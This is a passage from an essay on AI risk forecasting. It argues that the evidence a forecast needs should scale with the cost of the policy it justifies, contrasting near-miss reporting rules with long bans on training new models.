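Anyone can produce a frightening average by multiplying an unsupported probability by an enormous loss. If the true chance of the bad year is one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, its contribution falls from $5 billion a year to $50 million, and 20 years without a bad year isn't enough to show which probability is right. Jackson and colleagues add that extra detail can make a poorly supported model seem more accurate than it is. But many current estimates may be too low, because modellers cover only some of the ways things could go wrong.

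Weak forecasts also hurt people. The mistaken superpredator forecasts harmed teenagers rather than the forecasters. An unsupported AI forecast could lead a government to restrict useful systems or spend its limited safety budget on the wrong threat.

The amount of evidence a forecast needs should depend on what it is used to justify. A rule requiring companies to report near misses needs far less support than a 45-year prison sentence did, because the rule costs little, a government can repeal it, and it would produce some of the missing data. A long ban on training new models would need more support than a reporting rule, because it would cost more and people would lose any benefits those models might have brought.

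Sempere complains that AI forecasts are seldom tied to particular decisions. Forecasters could fix this by naming a precaution and the probability below which they would drop it. If they would still want near-miss reporting at a probability of one in 10,000, they don't need to settle whether the true probability is one in 100.
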